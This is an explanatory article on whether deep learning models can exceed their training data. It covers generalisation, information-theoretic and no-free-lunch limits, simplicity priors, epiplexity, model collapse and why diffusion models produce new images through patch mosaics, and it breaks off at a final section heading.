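# Can deep learning systems go beyond their training data?

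## What would it mean for a model to exceed its training data?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing the rules by hand. Engineers choose a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Today's chatbots and image generators are made this way. Because the examples are finite, people have long disagreed about whether such a system can do anything that the examples do not already contain. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "going beyond the data" means. The phrase has at least five meanings, and a system can succeed in one sense while failing in another.

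### Fitting a network to data

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. A network that reads handwritten digits takes in a picture as a list of brightness values and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. At first the parameters are random and the probabilities are worthless. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For N training examples with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, and a network f with parameters θ, the loss is usually an average:

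L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single example. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower L. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times. The formula includes only pictures from the training set.

The training examples already have labels, so fitting them is only an intermediate goal, as the chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out. The aim is to predict accurately on new examples from the same population. This is called generalisation, and developers measure it on held-out examples. They split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. They need the separate test set because a developer who keeps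 choosing versions by their validation scores leaks information about the validation set into the model, as Chollet and Watson (2025) explain in *Deep Learning with Python*.

A low training loss does not guarantee generalisation. Chollet and Watson take MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and shuffle the labels so that they no longer relate to the pictures. The training loss still falls because the network memorises the pictures one by one, but its results on held-out digits do not improve. Overfitting is a milder and more common form of this, in which the network learns quirks of its training examples that make its predictions on new ones worse.

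Large models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict or generate data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. The base model for any stage of further training is the model that stage starts from.

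When a model trains on trillions of tokens, a good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that it has gone beyond its training data, because the benchmark may not be held out. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that developers can no longer reasonably separate training text from benchmarks at this scale. Even rephrased benchmark questions in the training text can affect a model's score, and the usual search for matching word sequences misses them.

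### In and out of distribution

Statisticians treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this distribution would give ordinary digits a high probability and a photograph of a dog almost none. An input is out-of-distribution if it is very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution.

Much of machine learning theory assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery said this is never true in the real world. In one of her examples, a model trained on street pictures of Cambridge from one season starts to fail when there is snow on the ground. Her other example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers collected a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess so that it would stop driving through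 it. An owner replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his vacuum treated black stripes as cliffs. Developers can collect data for the changes they anticipate, but the changes they don't anticipate cause problems.

Training data alone does not determine how a network handles an unfamiliar input, because many functions fit any finite set of examples. A function that adds correctly up to ten digits and returns nonsense for longer numbers has the same loss on a training set of short sums as real addition. The function a network learns also depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one solution over others that fit the same data equally well. This bias may come from the network's architecture (the layout of its calculations), from how gradient descent updates the weights, or from a deliberate preference for simple functions.

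In practice, training on the same range of input lengths can be enough to determine one rule but not another. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes machines that learned binary addition from inputs of up to ten symbols. They gave the right sums at those lengths but scored only 72.2 to 83.2% at lengths of 41 to 500. Machines trained to reverse strings, also with inputs of up to ten symbols, learned the correct procedure in every run.

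### Five senses of exceeding the data

The five meanings are these:

1. New outputs: the model produces something that is not in the training data.
2. Performance above every source: the model does better than the best of its sources, a source being a person or process whose behaviour the training data record.
3. Unseen combinations and ranges: the model answers correctly when familiar parts come in a new combination (compositional generalisation), or when an input lies outside the range that training covered, such as a longer sequence or a larger value (extrapolation).
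4. New tasks: the model does a kind of work for which nobody trained it.
5. New knowledge: the model yields something true or useful that nobody had before.

Suppose an image generator learns from captioned pictures of coloured shapes. Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 possible pairings, but the training pictures cover only 20, with each shape appearing in two colours and each colour on two shapes. The 20 include red triangles and green circles but not green triangles.

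Given the caption "red triangle", the generator draws one at a size and position that no training picture has. The output is new, but this kind of novelty is easy to achieve, since a program that shifts a stored picture three pixels to the left also produces a new picture.

"Green triangle" is a harder caption because that combination never appeared in training. A table of the training pairings covers only 20 of the 100 possible combinations. A rule that handles shape and colour separately also stores 20 items, ten shapes and ten colours, but covers all 100. Another rule could draw each shape in the requested colour if that pairing appeared in training, and otherwise use one of the two colours the shape did appear in. It would reproduce all 20 training pairings but get the other 80 wrong. Since both rules fit the training pictures, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias.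 Whether real networks learn the right one has to be tested by experiment. If the training squares were all between 10 and 50 pixels wide, a caption specifying a 90-pixel square would test whether the model can go beyond its training range.

The generator, which learned to turn captions into pictures, could also be tested on a different task, such as naming the shape in a picture or counting the shapes. Success would be more impressive the less help the developer supplied. A model that names shapes after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pictures has been trained for the new task. Doing so zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone, with no examples in the prompt and no training aimed at the task, is a much stronger result.

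A model can also exceed its training data by performing better than every source in it. Suppose a model learns to predict the moves of weak chess players from records of their games. The players all blunder, but in different positions, so the move most of them would choose may be better than what any one of them reliably plays. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess model trained on game transcripts that could sometimes outperform every player in its data.

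Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the condition exactly. Let R be a score averaged over some chosen set of test inputs. The model exceeds its sources when

R(model) > maxᵢ R(sourceᵢ)

Whether a model counts as exceeding its training data depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. A chatbot that only equals a cryptographer on cryptography and a lawyer on international law will beat both of them on an exam that mixes the two subjects, even though it is no better than the relevant expert in either one. It can match both experts because, as Abreu and colleagues stress, a language model learns to imitate a group of people rather than any single person.

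The first proof of a theorem would be new knowledge. Such knowledge has to be correct and new to everyone, whereas a green triangle is new only to the generator. Mathematics gives the cleanest cases because people or a proof-checking program can test the result directly. A proposed drug has to be shown to be useful in a laboratory, and an output that nobody has tested is only a candidate for knowledge.

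### "The sum of its training data"

The phrase that a model is only the sum of its training data sounds like one claim. It can carry at least three.

"Training data" may refer to the stored examples. In that sense, an image generator exceeds its data when it draws a triangle in a position that none of the examples show, and the claim that models cannot exceed their training data is false of nearly every generator in use.

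Or it may refer to everything that follows from the examples. All 100 pairings follow from the 20, provided one grants that any shape can take any colour, which the pictures suggest but do not state. In mathematics this reading swallows almost everything. A textbook's axioms and rules of inference already determine every theorem that one can prove from them, so a proof that had escaped mathematicians for a century would count as part of the textbook, and finding it would not exceed the data at all. (Information theory offers stricter ways of putting the limit.)

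Exceeding the training data may also mean exceeding the abilities of the people who made it. Whoever drew the coloured shapes could draw all 100 pairings, count them and do many other things, so the generator falls far short of that person's abilities even when it draws a perfect green triangle. The chess imitator exceeds its training data in this sense if it beats all the players whose games it learned from.

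Chollet and Watson hold that a model contains only the priors of its architecture (the assumptions built into its design) and its training data. That is hard to dispute as a claim about where a model's contents come from, but it leaves open what a model can do by combining them.

The term "interpolation" causes a similar problem. One standard definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. A model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost surely falls outside the hull. Even a small MNIST image has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. By this definition, networks almost never interpolate,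 even on routine tasks.

People who say that networks "only interpolate" usually have another definition in mind, in which interpolating means moving along the region that natural data occupy. The manifold hypothesis holds that this region is a thin, structured part of the space of possible inputs. For example, nearly all grids of 784 brightness values look like static, and the few that look like digits form connected families in which one digit can gradually change into another. Averaging the pixels of two digits seldom produces a digit, so it usually isn't interpolation in this sense.

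In the coloured shapes example, whether the green triangle counts as interpolation depends on how we describe the pictures. On a black background, no weighted average of the training pictures gives a clean green triangle, because averaging a red triangle with a green circle gives a muddy overlap. If we describe each picture by its shape and colour, though, the green triangle combines a familiar shape with a familiar colour. The main question is whether a network learns the useful description.

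### Two positions

One camp holds that networks interpolate between, and recombine, what they learned in training. Chollet and Watson take a strong form of this view. They describe a trained model as a smooth curve through its data, an "interpolative database" in which a prompt works like an address. In their view, it can handle small departures from its training data, which they call local generalisation, but fails on anything with no near equivalent there. Their standard example is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on hundreds of thousands of addition problems. They say it becomes very accurate but never perfect, because it estimates answers from neighbouring sums and never learns the method of carrying digits. They also deny that a model with fixed parameters can recombine what it has stored to handle a new situation. But they exempt systems that search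 or keep learning while they work on a problem, and they credit one of these, OpenAI's o3 of December 2024, with signs of genuine fluid intelligence.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the milder claim that networks can learn general patterns, but that the regularities they find often fail to extend far beyond the data.

The opposing view is that networks learn reusable procedures. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that language models like its own Claude "learn their own strategies to solve problems" during training. Ruis and colleagues offer evidence for this view. They estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two language models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential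 documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but the answer to a mathematical question almost never did. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do that type of problem, in formulae or code, and a document that mattered for one question usually mattered for others of the same type. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is unlike retrieval. However, the problems were simple, and the researchers had picked types that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the result concerns familiar procedures applied to new numbers.

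Neural networks can hold an exact method for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, report a transformer that adds whole numbers and whose method they fully verified, including rare edge cases. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that idealised, infinitely wide networks can learn exact binary addition from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with input length. The proof relies on training data designed for the purpose, and the network matches its input against those examples as templates. Someone in the first camp could fairly call that interpolation that happens to be exact. Neither result shows that ordinary training on ordinary data will find the method.

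The two descriptions may even fit the same kind of network under different training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, with arbitrary tokens as A and B. In some training sets each token always had the same role, so a network could succeed by learning which tokens were As and which were Bs, without learning the pattern. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did very well on held-out sequences of this kind but failed when the researchers swapped the tokens' roles. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed both tests. Plain non-transformer networks behaved in much the same way, so Li and Webb concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the data rather than the architecture. When tokens could take either role, networks with small vocabularies first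 solved the task with simple token statistics, and developed an internal representation of the abstract rule only after training continued well past the point where their accuracy levelled off.

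## Can a model learn more than its data contains?

The case that a model cannot learn more than its data contains rests on two mathematical arguments. Information theory limits what any processing can extract from a dataset, and the no-free-lunch argument limits what anyone can infer from a dataset about cases outside it. People accept the mathematics but disagree about how much it rules out, because both arguments make assumptions that real learning systems may not meet.

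### The limit from information theory

Information theory measures information in bits. The entropy H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is roughly the average number of bits it takes to record its value, which is one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X has no other route to Z. Mathematicians write this as X→Y→Z, and the data processing inequality states that in every such chain

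I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, X could be the opinions of an electorate, Y the answers of 1,000 people in a poll, and Z a model trained on those answers. However long it trains, the model cannot contain more information about the electorate than the answers do. Random choices during training don't help, since the inequality also covers random processing. But the inequality applies only while the poll is the model's sole source of information about the electorate, so it no longer applies if the model can question more voters.

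A similar limit holds for single objects, without any probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that does not depend on x. The bound holds because a program that prints x, joined to a program that computes f, prints f(x). If x is the training set and f is the training procedure, the trained network's complexity can exceed the data's by at most about the length of the training code, including any random seed.

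### Unseen cases and no free lunch

Suppose a learner has to predict 0 or 1 for every three-bit input. There are 8 inputs, from 000 to 111, and the learner has seen the right output for 5 of them. Each of the other 3 could have either output, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions fit what it has seen.

Whatever method is used to predict the three missing outputs, one of the 8 functions agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two of them, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. If all 8 functions are equally likely, the average score is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5 out of 3. Tossing a coin or always answering 0 gives the same average. The no-free-lunch argument generalises this to show that all predictors are equally good on unseen inputs when averaged over every function that fits the data. Seeing a sixth or seventh input leaves fewer outputs to predict, but the result still holds for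 those that remain.

To do better, a learner has to favour some of the 8 functions over others. Suppose the five examples are 000, 001 and 010, each with output 0, and 100 and 101, each with output 1. The only rule that depends on a single bit and fits these examples is "copy the first bit". A learner that prefers single-bit rules will therefore predict 0 for 011 and 1 for both 110 and 111. It scores 3 out of 3 if the true function copies the first bit, and 0 out of 3 if the true function does the opposite on every unseen input. The examples are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the unseen outputs, and the learner has to rely on its inductive bias to predict them.

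### When a preference for simple rules works

The same problem arises in realistic settings. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could instead learn a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow, since this rule fits the training pictures equally well. A network can also represent this rule almost as easily as the intended one.

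This is a modern version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally.

Aaronson and colleagues rule out grue by preferring sparse rules, meaning rules that depend on few features of the input. "Green" depends on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. Their main theorem supposes that the true rule f uses at most k of n features and that the learner considers only rules of this kind. Let the number of training examples be at least

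m = C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule h that fits the examples has an error of at most ε. This holds for any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that f and h use, however the other features change. C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of rules is. The learner does not need to know in advance which features matter, and going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the k log n term.

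The match has to cover the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true one. If the true rule is "copy x₁" and x₂ is 0 throughout training, a rule that copies x₁ but flips it when x₂ is 1 fits every training example, yet gets every test answer wrong if x₂ is always 1 in the test. A learner allowed to use two features can choose this rule, unlike one restricted to a single feature, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the rule once x₂ changes.

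Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on American census data. They trained a linear classifier on records of 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 available input columns the classifier used. Its accuracy in Texas, weighted equally between the two income groups, peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns. It was lower with about 700 columns (77.3%) and with only 8 (81.7%). On held-out Californians, the versions with about 100 and 700 columns scored 87.5% and 87.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the difference in Texas. The researchers present this result as an association. They could not check the theorem's condition because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

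In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for other measures of simplicity. One guarantee requires the true model to be simpler, by a fixed margin, than every wrong model that fits the training data. Another requires no margin, but models almost as simple as the true one must make similar predictions.

All such results depend on how one measures simplicity. Goodman pointed out that people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would find "green" more complicated, because they would need a date to define it. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, the best-known formal version of the preference for simplicity, has the same problem. In it, a program's probability falls exponentially with its length, but *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that one can choose the programming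 language to make almost any rule count as simple on finite data. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the space of features, so that rotating the axes makes no difference, but this version still requires sensible features.

It is also unclear how far these proofs apply to real networks. Classical theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that no comparable proof links this kind of simplicity to generalisation. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues is classical in this sense. It covers a learner restricted to sparse rules and does not show that gradient descent finds them.

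### Observers with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the limits from information theory but argue that they leave out an important factor, the amount of computation required. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so by Shannon's measure someone who knows the product learns nothing from being told the factors. But someone who could not have factored the product would learn a great deal.

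Finzi and colleagues describe three apparent paradoxes that arise from ignoring this cost:

1. Deterministic processing cannot add information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, ended up with megabytes of strategy in its weights.
2. The total information in two things is the same in whichever order one learns them. Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.
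3. A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. Yet prediction can require more than production does. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

A pseudorandom generator makes the first paradox precise. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from true randomness. Cryptographers assume that such generators exist. If one turns 256 random bits into a million, the output still has only 256 bits of entropy, but nearly all of the million bits are unpredictable to an observer with limited computing time. Deterministic computation has therefore increased the information this observer faces, though the added information is useless noise.

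To separate noise from useful structure, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. They pick the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with that program's help, which is small when the program predicts well. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random. A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign all strings equal probability. A string that repeats 01 endlessly has little of either.

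Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their loss curves. At each step i they compare the loss on a fresh example Zᵢ under the current model Pᵢ with the loss on the same example under the final model P_M, and add up the differences:

epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the data are noise, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the pattern is trivial, the loss drops at once and the area is small. A long, slow decline gives a large area. To use this as an estimate, the researchers also look for the model size and training length that give the shortest total code within the compute limit.

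Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their loss-curve method is not rigorous. They offer a stricter method, which trains a student network on samples produced by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. It takes 2 to 10 times as long. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

### Structure from simple rules

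Conway's Game of Life shows how a very short program can produce data that contains a lot to learn. On a grid of live and dead cells, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, oscillators and "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid many steps ahead by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer without enough has to recognise the patterns and learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Predicting the grid this way takes a longer program than the rules, so the weaker observer has more structure to learn.

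Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. They tested the idea on simpler systems, rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Transformers had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the networks learned quickly. With rule 30 the loss did not fall, so the output had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss fell slowly and kept falling, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

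In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity at first rose as compute increased. Above a certain level of compute, the step-by-step networks gave a shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably found the simple rule and no longer needed the patterns.

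In another test relevant to the third paradox, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of the probabilities that each of 8 symbols would follow another. The researchers showed a small transformer the table with some parts missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, the transformer had to use the visible parts of the table and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. It reached the loss expected from combining the two. The program only looked up probabilities in the table, so the transformer had learned an inference method that the program never used.

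Such structure can help with other tasks. The researchers trained models on online chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the game might have reached that position, and it gave higher epiplexity. They then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples per task. The model trained on the second order was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

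Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts and does not guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random, which shows how little structure a dataset may contain.

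All of this is consistent with the data processing inequality and the no-free-lunch argument. More computation can reveal what follows from the data and a set of rules, but not which of the 8 functions in the three-bit example is the true one.

### Training on a model's own output

Even if computation can create useful information, training a model on whatever it generates tends in practice to make it worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on model-generated data causes what they called model collapse. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution disappear, and the model drifts towards a degenerate version of what it first learned.

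*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes repeated training on generated data as a chain. Developers train a model on real data, use it to generate a new dataset, train the next model on that, and so on. If each later model is trained only on the previous one's output, the data processing inequality applies at every step, so information about the original data cannot increase, and random sampling tends to reduce it.

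Suppose one caption in a thousand mentions a lynx, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 captions to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions a lynx is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and the successor learns only the frequencies in those captions, it will never mention a lynx, and neither will any later model in the chain. Real networks add errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and training does not find the best possible fit. These errors can also widen the distribution. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies image-generation methods to artificial data and reports that the model's samples became more and more dispersed over the generations when too few fresh examples were added.

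Adding real data helps, but researchers disagree about how much. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes studies which find that the error levels off when all the original data is kept alongside the synthetic data, and others which prove that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data remains high. It also describes one study that found collapse even with mixed data, and another that argues that keeping the old data only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The studies used different models and mixed the data in different ways, so their results do not establish a single safe proportion of synthetic data.

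Developers, however, usually filter out poor examples before training on a model's output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses the effect of a verifier, a program or procedure that checks proposed answers, in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Retraining on the examples that pass can make the model strictly better in the short term, depending on how many synthetic examples there are, how selective the verifier is and how biased its judgements are. A good verifier adds information that the model did not have, so each model no longer learns only from the previous one.

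This is why synthetic data can be valuable in one setting and harmful in another. Every row that rule 54 generates is correct by construction, so a network can train on billions of them without inheriting a mistake, whereas captions sampled from an imperfect model carry its errors. Epiplexity measures structure whether or not that structure is true of the world, so images from a generator that has drifted far from reality may still contain plenty to learn. A program can check a sum using only the rules of arithmetic, but developers have to return to the original captions or collect new ones to get the lynx back.

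## Why do image generators make images that are not in their training set?

An image generator that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training set. Real generators make new pictures because they don't reach this perfect solution, and researchers have worked out in some detail how they fall short.

### How a diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Imagen and many other well-known generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

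During training, a program takes a picture x and mixes its pixel values with random noise ε:

y = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

y is the clean picture when a is 1 and pure noise when a is 0. The network receives y and predicts the noise ε. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over many pictures and noise levels.

A noisy picture could have come from many different clean ones, so the best prediction of the noise is an average over these possibilities, weighted by their probability. Dividing this average by −b gives the score, which is the direction in which the probability of y increases most steeply. A network that predicts noise well has therefore learned how to change a noisy picture to make it look more like the training data.

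To generate a picture, the program starts by filling every pixel with random noise. The network then calculates the score, and the program moves the picture a little in that direction. They repeat these steps at lower and lower noise levels until the picture is clean. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the caption.

### Why a perfect learner would only copy

Because the loss covers only the n training pictures x₁ to xₙ, the best possible score has an exact formula:

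s(y) = (1/b²) Σ wᵢ(y) · (a·xᵢ − y)

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − a·xᵢ‖²/2b²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − a·xⱼ‖²/2b²)

The term a·xᵢ − y is an arrow from the noisy picture y to a·xᵢ, a faded version of training picture i. Its weight wᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of that picture. The weights add up to 1, and the nearest training picture has the largest weight.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, each with 100 pixels, one all black (every pixel at −1) and the other all white (every pixel at +1). If S is the sum of the pixel values in y, the formula gives odds of e^(2aS/b²) in favour of white. Near the start, when a is 0.1, random noise with a sum of 5 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. The picture therefore moves slightly towards white, which increases S, and as the noise level falls, the same S gives higher odds. By the time a reaches 0.5, a sum of only 20 gives odds of nearly 400 billion to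 one. The black picture then has almost no influence, and the process ends at exactly the white picture. Other starting noise leads to the black picture, but none leads to a new one. With a million training pictures, the process would still always end at a copy of one of them.

### A mosaic of patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) identifies two limits that keep convolutional networks from reaching this solution. These networks process a picture by passing the same small filters over every part of it. The first limit is locality, which means that each step updates a pixel using only a window of pixels around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

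Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score a network can compute within these limits. The formula is almost the same, but it compares the window around each pixel with every window of that size in the training set, so each pixel has its own weights. Distant parts of the picture can then come to match patches from different training images. Equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of training images, and locality alone would combine patches from different images but leave each patch in its original position. With both, a patch can end up anywhere, although in practice the blank padding around an image's edges gives the network some information about the positions of nearby pixels.

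They also proved that, if the process settles on a final picture, every pixel in it equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In the black and white example with 3 × 3 windows, each pixel must have the majority colour of the block around it. A picture that is black on the left and white on the right meets this condition, but a single white pixel on a black background does not. The number of new pictures possible from just two training images therefore grows exponentially with picture size.

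For a rough count, suppose we cut 100 training images into quarters and take each quarter of a new picture from any of the 100. This gives at most 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations, and only 100 of them are the original images. Not all of the others would be acceptable pictures, because neighbouring quarters have to fit together.

The formula can generate pictures without a neural network, so Kamb and Ganguli could compare each of its pictures with one from a trained network. They trained two types of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and animals, and celebrity faces. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of random noise. The formula matched the ResNet better than the U-Net. The median r² between the pixels of the ResNet's pictures and the formula's was 0.94 to 0.96 on the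 four collections, where 1 is a perfect match. (The paper's main text gives 0.90 for two of them.) The formula for a perfect learner, which always copies training images, scored 0.42 to 0.68.

The theory does not predict the size of the window, so Kamb and Ganguli measured it in the trained networks. It starts large and shrinks to 3 × 3 pixels for the last few steps. The test is therefore not fully independent of the networks, but a single window size per step could hardly produce such a close match on individual pictures by itself.

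Given the same noise, the formula even reproduced the networks' occasional mistakes, such as trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. Late in the process the window is less than about 5 pixels wide, so part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are. Distant parts can still affect each other indirectly over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) found in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* that in small convolutional models, the correlation between separate pixels grows much as a simple physical theory of Brownian motion predicts.

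### Where the patch theory falls short

The theory covers only networks built entirely from convolutions. Many generators also use attention, which lets every part of a picture directly influence every other part. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with an existing U-Net that had attention and was trained on the objects and animals, the median r² fell to 0.77, though assuming that the network copies training images did much worse, at 0.48. Most often the network's picture resembled the mosaic but had a more coherent object and a smoother background. They have no quantitative theory of how attention does this. Patches may still matter in such networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that image diffusion models share a local bias, and attributes a significant part of their generalisation to denoising by patches.

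Locality does not fully explain this, even for convolutional networks. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) compares several versions of a U-Net trained on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, made fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times, so that each output pixel depends on a larger area of the image, mostly reproduced training images, while one that shrinks it twice made badly distorted faces. These results fit the patch theory, but reducing the number of channels (the features that the network calculates at each position) also made the faces blurry, even though the area each pixel depends on stayed the same size.

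Levine and Weiss also show that a network can easily make new pictures that aren't any good. If the denoiser can only multiply the pixels by fixed numbers and add them up, it learns just the average of the training pictures and how their pixels vary together. The faces it generates are new but blurry. Realistic new pictures require an inductive bias that suits the kind of picture in the training set, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch argument.

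### Different training images, the same new faces

If a generator has learned what faces look like in general, the particular faces it trained on should matter little. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* by training pairs of U-Nets on sets of faces with no images in common, then generating images from both networks starting with the same noise.

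Two networks trained on separate sets of 1 to 100 face images produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000 images each, their pictures still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000 each, the networks made nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set. At that size, they also removed noise equally well from training images and new ones. The results were similar with pictures of bedrooms and with a different convolutional network.

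Mosaics made from two different sets of 100,000 faces come out the same, probably because the sets contain almost the same small patches.

The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the success with 100,000 images as evidence of a strong inductive bias that suits photographs. They found that the networks represent a picture using wave-like patterns that follow its contours, and remove noise by keeping the strong patterns and shrinking the weak ones. The networks used some of these patterns even on artificial images where they were a poor choice. Two networks can therefore agree because they share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that they have learned the true distribution. The bias may be specific to convolutional networks, since *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*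 (2025) finds no sign of these wave-like patterns in diffusion models built from transformers.

### Why good pictures come before copies

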